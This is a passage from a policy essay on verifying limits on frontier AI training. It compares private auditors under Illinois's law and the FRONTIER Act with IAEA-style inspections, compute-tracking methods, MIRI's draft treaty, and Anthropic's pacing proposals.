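Auditors must give reasonable assurance on each duty, with an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative finding makes the overall opinion negative. Many platforms received a negative overall opinion in the first round, which shows that auditors will sometimes criticise a paying client. But the overall opinion reveals little about how serious the problems were, because either a faulty form or a neglected danger to children can make it negative. For an exempted run, separate opinions on compute and data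 would avoid this problem.

Critics objected that many of the duties are vague. A platform must take "reasonable" measures against a risk, and its auditor must decide what counts as reasonable, often starting from the platform's own definition. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its risk assessment procedure without judging whether the assessment was right. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, so readers learned least about the most disputed duties. Redactions in the published reports made the audits harder to check.

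In 2024, before the first reports appeared, Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann warned that traditional audit firms might reduce technical investigations to standard checklists. They also feared that subcontracting and tight deadlines would weaken the work. Illinois's Act carries the same risk because it requires auditors to follow accepted practices that the profession hasn't yet agreed on.

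### Arguments over cost, readiness and capture

Supporters of compulsory audits say the requirement affects only companies that can afford it. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Ripon Advance that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a level 1 audit would cost at most 0.12% of the revenue of the smallest developer that Illinois's law covers. A deeper audit costing $5 million a year would take 1% of that revenue.

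Besides paying the fee, a developer needs engineers to find records and answer questions, and one subject to several laws may have to do this more than once. Avoiding that repetition is the main argument for a single national standard. Obernolte says the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". But any weakness in a single standard would apply nationwide, and states could no longer try something stricter.

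State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, argued for putting safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Pritzker told reporters that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but that many of them "are captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. A safety group complained that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, which would have blocked state laws for three years, did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers a list of subjects but has no end date.

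The strongest objection to requiring audits soon is that too few competent firms may exist. Developers would then hire whoever is available, and a poor audit may be worse than none if people trust it. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this, since the largest developers wouldn't need a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one with room for a new client. Illinois instead set a fixed date, which gives firms a reason to recruit and train people now. Without a fixed date, the market may never develop.

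Brundage and colleagues want to prevent capture with a body modelled on the PCAOB that would approve auditors and inspect their work. They also want limits on people moving between developers and audit firms, and urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the audited company. The FRONTIER Act includes licensing but leaves most of the independence rules to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write them. Illinois relies on its ban on financial interests.

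Licensing can make capture easier, because a few licensed firms could lobby for rules that suit their methods and keep rivals out. Without licensing, a developer can look for the most lenient firm that meets a loose definition of competence. In Gujarat, an authority assigns auditors to polluting plants, but neither Illinois nor the sponsors of the federal bill chose this approach for AI developers.

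## Nuclear inspection in Iraq and proposals for verifying an AI training halt

The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act would send auditors to developers that say they have trained a large model. Under a moratorium, a government would also want to know whether anyone was training one in secret, including in countries where its auditors have no right to inspect. Nuclear inspectors faced this problem in Iraq, where they checked declared material for years while the government ran a secret weapons programme.

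### Iraq's declared uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't turn their civilian nuclear material into bombs. Each country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. Inspectors compare these declarations with what they can count, weigh and measure, and use seals and cameras to detect anyone moving material between visits.

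Iraq's nuclear inspection agreement took effect in 1972. Iraq's most sensitive declared material was highly enriched uranium fuel, which France and the Soviet Union had supplied for research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors came about twice a year, went to the places where Iraq said the fuel was, and found it. They didn't routinely enter other buildings on the same site, where Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium.

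Iraq also built a plant at Tarmiya to enrich uranium with large electromagnets. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few people abroad were looking for it. Thousands of Iraqis worked on the weapons programme while the accounts for the declared fuel still balanced.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq secretly began preparing to make a bomb from the declared fuel as well. Inspectors counted the fuel that November and found all of it. Their count was correct, but they could not tell from it what Iraq planned to do with the fuel or what it was building elsewhere.

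The Gulf War of early 1991 stopped the work. That April the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to disclose its nuclear weapons programme and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. A defector described the electromagnets, and American intelligence spotted Iraqis moving them. In June inspectors photographed a convoy carrying the equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July.

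### From correct declarations to complete ones

The IAEA had concentrated on declared sites, though its agreements covered all of a country's peaceful nuclear material, declared or not, and let it ask for special inspections elsewhere. After Iraq, the agency's board confirmed that inspectors should also look for undeclared material. But when the IAEA asked North Korea in 1993 to let it inspect two suspected waste sites, the government refused.

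In 1997 the board approved the model Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement. A country that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, the factories that make enrichment equipment, its research on producing nuclear fuel, and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit many of these places on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They can wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that detect microscopic particles of enriched uranium. The country may cover up commercially sensitive equipment as long as the inspectors can still check what they came to check.

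The IAEA's conclusions about a country depend on what its inspectors could do there. It can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use only if the Additional Protocol is in force, and usually only after years of evaluation. Otherwise, it can conclude this only about the material the country declared. Some countries have never accepted the protocol, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

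An authority for AI training could likewise distinguish two kinds of audit opinion. For the narrower one, an auditor would certify the figures for a declared run and would have no mandate to search for others. For the broader one, the auditor would certify that the developer had accounted for all the chips it was known to control, which would require access to the whole company. Neither opinion would cover chips nobody knew about.

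AI inspectors also have no equivalent of the cloth wipes that nuclear inspectors use to collect particles of enriched uranium. Those particles are very hard to clean up, but a developer can erase a chip's memory in moments.

### Where an undeclared run might show up

A secret run is easier to find if the compute limit is high. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 8,000 chips for a year and draw about 8 megawatts, at one kilowatt per chip. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used the equivalent of about 300 chips for a year. That many chips would draw only 300 kilowatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building.

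Erben and colleagues describe several ways to look for undeclared runs. Cloud providers could identify customers who rent large amounts of compute, find out who ultimately owns them, and ask what the compute is for. Banks already make similar checks to prevent money laundering. A 2023 US executive order called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers training highly capable models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

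Customer checks won't find a developer that owns its chips, so Erben and colleagues also suggest mapping large clusters. Some companies announce their purchases, as Meta did with 350,000 H100s. A government could require other owners to report theirs. The 2023 order asked for reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. But a cluster just under that size could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month at 40% utilisation, so a moratorium would need a much lower reporting threshold.

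Chip makers could disclose large sales, which would help reveal clusters missing from the map. Satellite images and electricity data could reveal others. Erben and colleagues think this monitoring may be best kept as a last resort for high-risk actors suspected of persistent fraud, because it is intrusive.

Employees may know about a run that doesn't appear in any of these records. The AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues want people at both cloud providers and AI developers to be able to report safely, including anonymously.

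These measures work best in the countries that make the chips and host the data centres, so the EU could do relatively little alone.

### Accounting for known and hidden chips

The 2025 report *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four tasks. For declared computing, inspectors need to confirm that a model and its outputs were produced as claimed, and that the declared models, data and code have the required properties. For undeclared computing, they need to account for the use of every known data centre, and to confirm that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

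For an exempted run, a private auditor with enough access could work on the first three tasks by checking the compute figure, searching the data for forbidden material, and asking what the developer's other chips were doing. The fourth task requires searching a country, which takes police powers, intelligence agencies or the consent of its government.

The report proposes six largely independent layers of evidence. Three would use equipment: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, could cover all four tasks, so anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once.

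Only the layers that depend on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. The report expects that the equipment could still be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress.

| Method | What it could reveal | Available now? | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Who rents enough chips for a large run | Technically yes, but governments would have to require them | Use its own chips or split the rental among front companies |
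| Register of large clusters | Who owns enough chips, and where | Partly, from public announcements | Leave a cluster off the register |
| Chip sales records | Clusters missing from the register | Sellers have records, but governments would have to require disclosure | Buy through resellers or smugglers |
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres | Yes, for big sites | Use small or disguised sites |
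| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Any kind of breach | Yes, with uncertain results | Involve only a few loyal people |
| Monitoring in or attached to chips | What the chips are calculating | Not reliably | Train on chips without it |

Whether whistleblowers would reveal a secret training run is hard to predict, because people who work under the same threat don't act independently. If 100 people knew about a run and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 63%, but a shared threat could make it lower. Thousands of Iraqis worked on the weapons programme, and inspectors learned its true size only after the war.

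The report's methods also have a lower limit. They cover projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so they would not cover a run the size of V3's if it were spread over a year on 300 chips.

### MIRI's draft treaty and the Oxford report

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, has drafted a complete treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to pre-train V3. Governments would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP to an international technical body before it started, and the body would monitor the run.

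The draft would also require anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s to keep it in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Sixteen H100s running at 400 trillion operations a second each would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a developer using a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would need years to break the ban. The developer could try to link many such clusters, and the draft's limits on network speed and memory are partly meant to prevent that.

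The United States and China would initially control the treaty's executive council, and its members would pay for the technical body. Each country would also run its own verification in parallel. Scher and colleagues explain that parties in a low-trust environment must be able to verify compliance "to their satisfaction". The articles on the coalition and on training give private auditors no role, although a government could presumably hire contractors for its own checks.

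*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also treats verification as something states do to one another. It concludes that countries couldn't verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. One of its schemes would install verification hardware in data centres and build another data centre that both sides inspect and trust. This shared centre would test confidential records and reveal only whether they met the rules.

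Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assume developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as big ones. Their definition of verification doesn't exclude private firms, but a firm's certificate would be only one piece of evidence for a state making its own judgment.

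### Calls from AI companies to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. The company expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. A credible pause would need rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates. Anthropic didn't propose a verifier, public or private.

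In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together.

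In September, Amodei gave outside evaluators a larger role, calling embedded third-party evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. He listed coordination with authoritarian governments as a separate step with its own verification problems. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft quickly backed the September call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

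In his November essay, Amodei still described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His proposed legislation would instead slow development with a speed limit and capability thresholds. It would also require testing by government agencies, licensed outside organisations or both, according to the passages quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, so private auditors could have a formal role in the United States.

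### Checking a speed limit

The speed limit is a waiting period after a developer trains a significantly more capable model. During that time, the developer couldn't use the model to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days and letting an agency extend the period. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, though it will still use new models for safety and security research.

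An embedded evaluator could check this by looking at which projects used the new model during the wait. Some uses would be hard to classify. If the model finds a fault in training software while an engineer is working on security, the repair may also speed up the next training run. The authority would have to decide whether that counts, just as it would have to decide which operations count toward a compute limit. It would also need a test for which models are capable enough to trigger the wait, so that the developer doesn't make that decision alone.

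Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. An auditor asked to certify the delay would have to show that no such run had begun on any chips Anthropic owns or rents, which is much harder than checking a declared run.

The capability thresholds would let the government block the training or deployment of models that became more capable without matching improvements in safety and security. An audit of compute and data couldn't establish whether safety and security had kept pace. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research and development. Checking a cap would be closer to an auditor's work, but the auditor would have to classify all of a company's computing as either research and development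 or other uses.

Critics think the proposed delays are too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that a 14-day wait for each of six generations of models would gain only 84 days. Lifland's modelling suggests, with wide uncertainty, that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, because many years of delay may be necessary and the US lead over China is much shorter.

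### Public inspectors or private auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, mostly in the United States, to work out who should audit advanced AI. Public bodies did more of the auditing where failures could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and compliance was expensive to verify. In aviation, for example, public bodies help develop the audits, collect evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under a public body's supervision.

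An exempted training run looks more like aviation. The auditor would see some of the developer's most valuable secrets, the tests would be expensive and unfamiliar, and a mistake could affect people everywhere. Stein and colleagues would give such work to a public body or to experts it appoints. They would accept auditors chosen by the audited company only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. However, they studied how countries divide the work rather than which arrangement catches more violations, and considered only domestic audits.

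Public inspectors can have powers that no contract gives a private firm. A law can let them enter a building without the owner's consent, require a chip maker to show them its sales records, and make lying to them a crime. They can follow a lead from one company to another. They also don't have to worry about losing clients. The IAEA's member countries fund it collectively, so a country can't replace the agency's inspectors with more lenient ones, although it can object to individual inspectors.

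Private firms can pay engineers more than most governments can. They can also expand quickly when several developers need audits at once, which matters to a developer whose chips sit idle while it waits for permission to train. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI, far more than the 36 in the EU's evaluation unit. Developers may also prefer to show their records to a firm bound by contract rather than to a government that could use them for its own AI projects.

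The staffing argument is weaker if there are few exempted runs. If each audit took ten people three months, five runs a year would take about 13 person-years of work, which even a small agency could manage. An agency would need many more people to search for undeclared runs, and private auditors could do little of that work.

An authority could also appoint and pay private experts itself, an arrangement that Stein and colleagues treat as a separate category. This gives the authority specialist skills without making the developer the experts' client. Stein and colleagues warn that many publicly appointed auditors still have conflicts of interest, for example because they also sell consulting.

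### Why another government might reject a certificate

A domestic regulator can rely on a private auditor partly because it can inspect the auditor's files, withdraw its accreditation and take it to court. A foreign government usually can't do any of these things.

The foreign government may also distrust the regulator. Domestic audits protect a government from a company that lies to it, but in an international dispute the government itself may want the company to cheat, to gain a military or economic lead. The government could order the auditor to sign, or choose not to look for a second run. Replacing the private auditor with a domestic public inspector wouldn't help, and might make the foreign government more suspicious.

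A regulator may need to know only whether one developer kept to its permit, but a rival government needs to know about every large run in the country, including any by the military or intelligence agencies, which may never apply for a permit. An accurate certificate for one commercial run would not rule out undeclared runs elsewhere, just as the IAEA's finding that all of Iraq's declared fuel was present did not rule out a secret weapons program.

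Governments have had a similar dispute over financial audits. China long prevented American inspectors from examining Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in those companies' shares if the obstruction lasted three years. China agreed to full inspections in 2022, and the Americans found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they examined. The United States could threaten to exclude companies that wanted American investors, but would have much less leverage over a Chinese AI developer that needed nothing from it.

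### Mixed designs

Nuclear inspection already combines domestic and international checks. Plant operators keep records, a national authority compiles the country's accounts, and IAEA inspectors verify them with their own measurements. For AI, a domestic private auditor could attest to each exempted run, and the national authority could send the figures and hashes of the records to an international body. Inspectors from that body would then repeat some of the tests.

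The private audit would still help the foreign inspectors. Before they arrived, the auditor could correct honest mistakes and settle how to count attention or synthetic data, so the inspectors could spend their time looking for deception. But the inspectors would have to choose their own samples and use equipment they trusted. If the host country picked the training segments to re-run or supplied the only computers, it could control what the inspectors found.

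After years of suspicion about each other's nuclear programmes, Argentina and Brazil created a shared agency in 1991 that uses joint teams. Inspectors from each country check the other's sites. The IAEA also inspects both countries and reaches its own conclusions. The United States and China could form similar teams for exempted runs, but each side's inspectors would learn things that could help its own developers. The shared data centre that Harack and colleagues describe could reduce this problem if inspectors saw only the result of each test.

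A government can also hire private experts to inspect another country. Under the 1987 treaty eliminating American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the United States used employees of a private contractor, Hughes, to help monitor the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. Hughes worked for the government that wanted to detect cheating, not for the factory. An AI audit firm hired on these terms would have little reason to be lenient, though the inspected country might worry that it would steal secrets or exaggerate problems to please its client.

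All these arrangements begin with declared sites. To inspect a hidden data centre, governments would need intelligence about its location and a right to demand access. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI's draft uses as a model, lets its members request a challenge inspection of any site, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Under MIRI's draft, the executive council would approve challenge inspections, and its proactive decisions would require consensus. Unless the treaty made an exception, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory.
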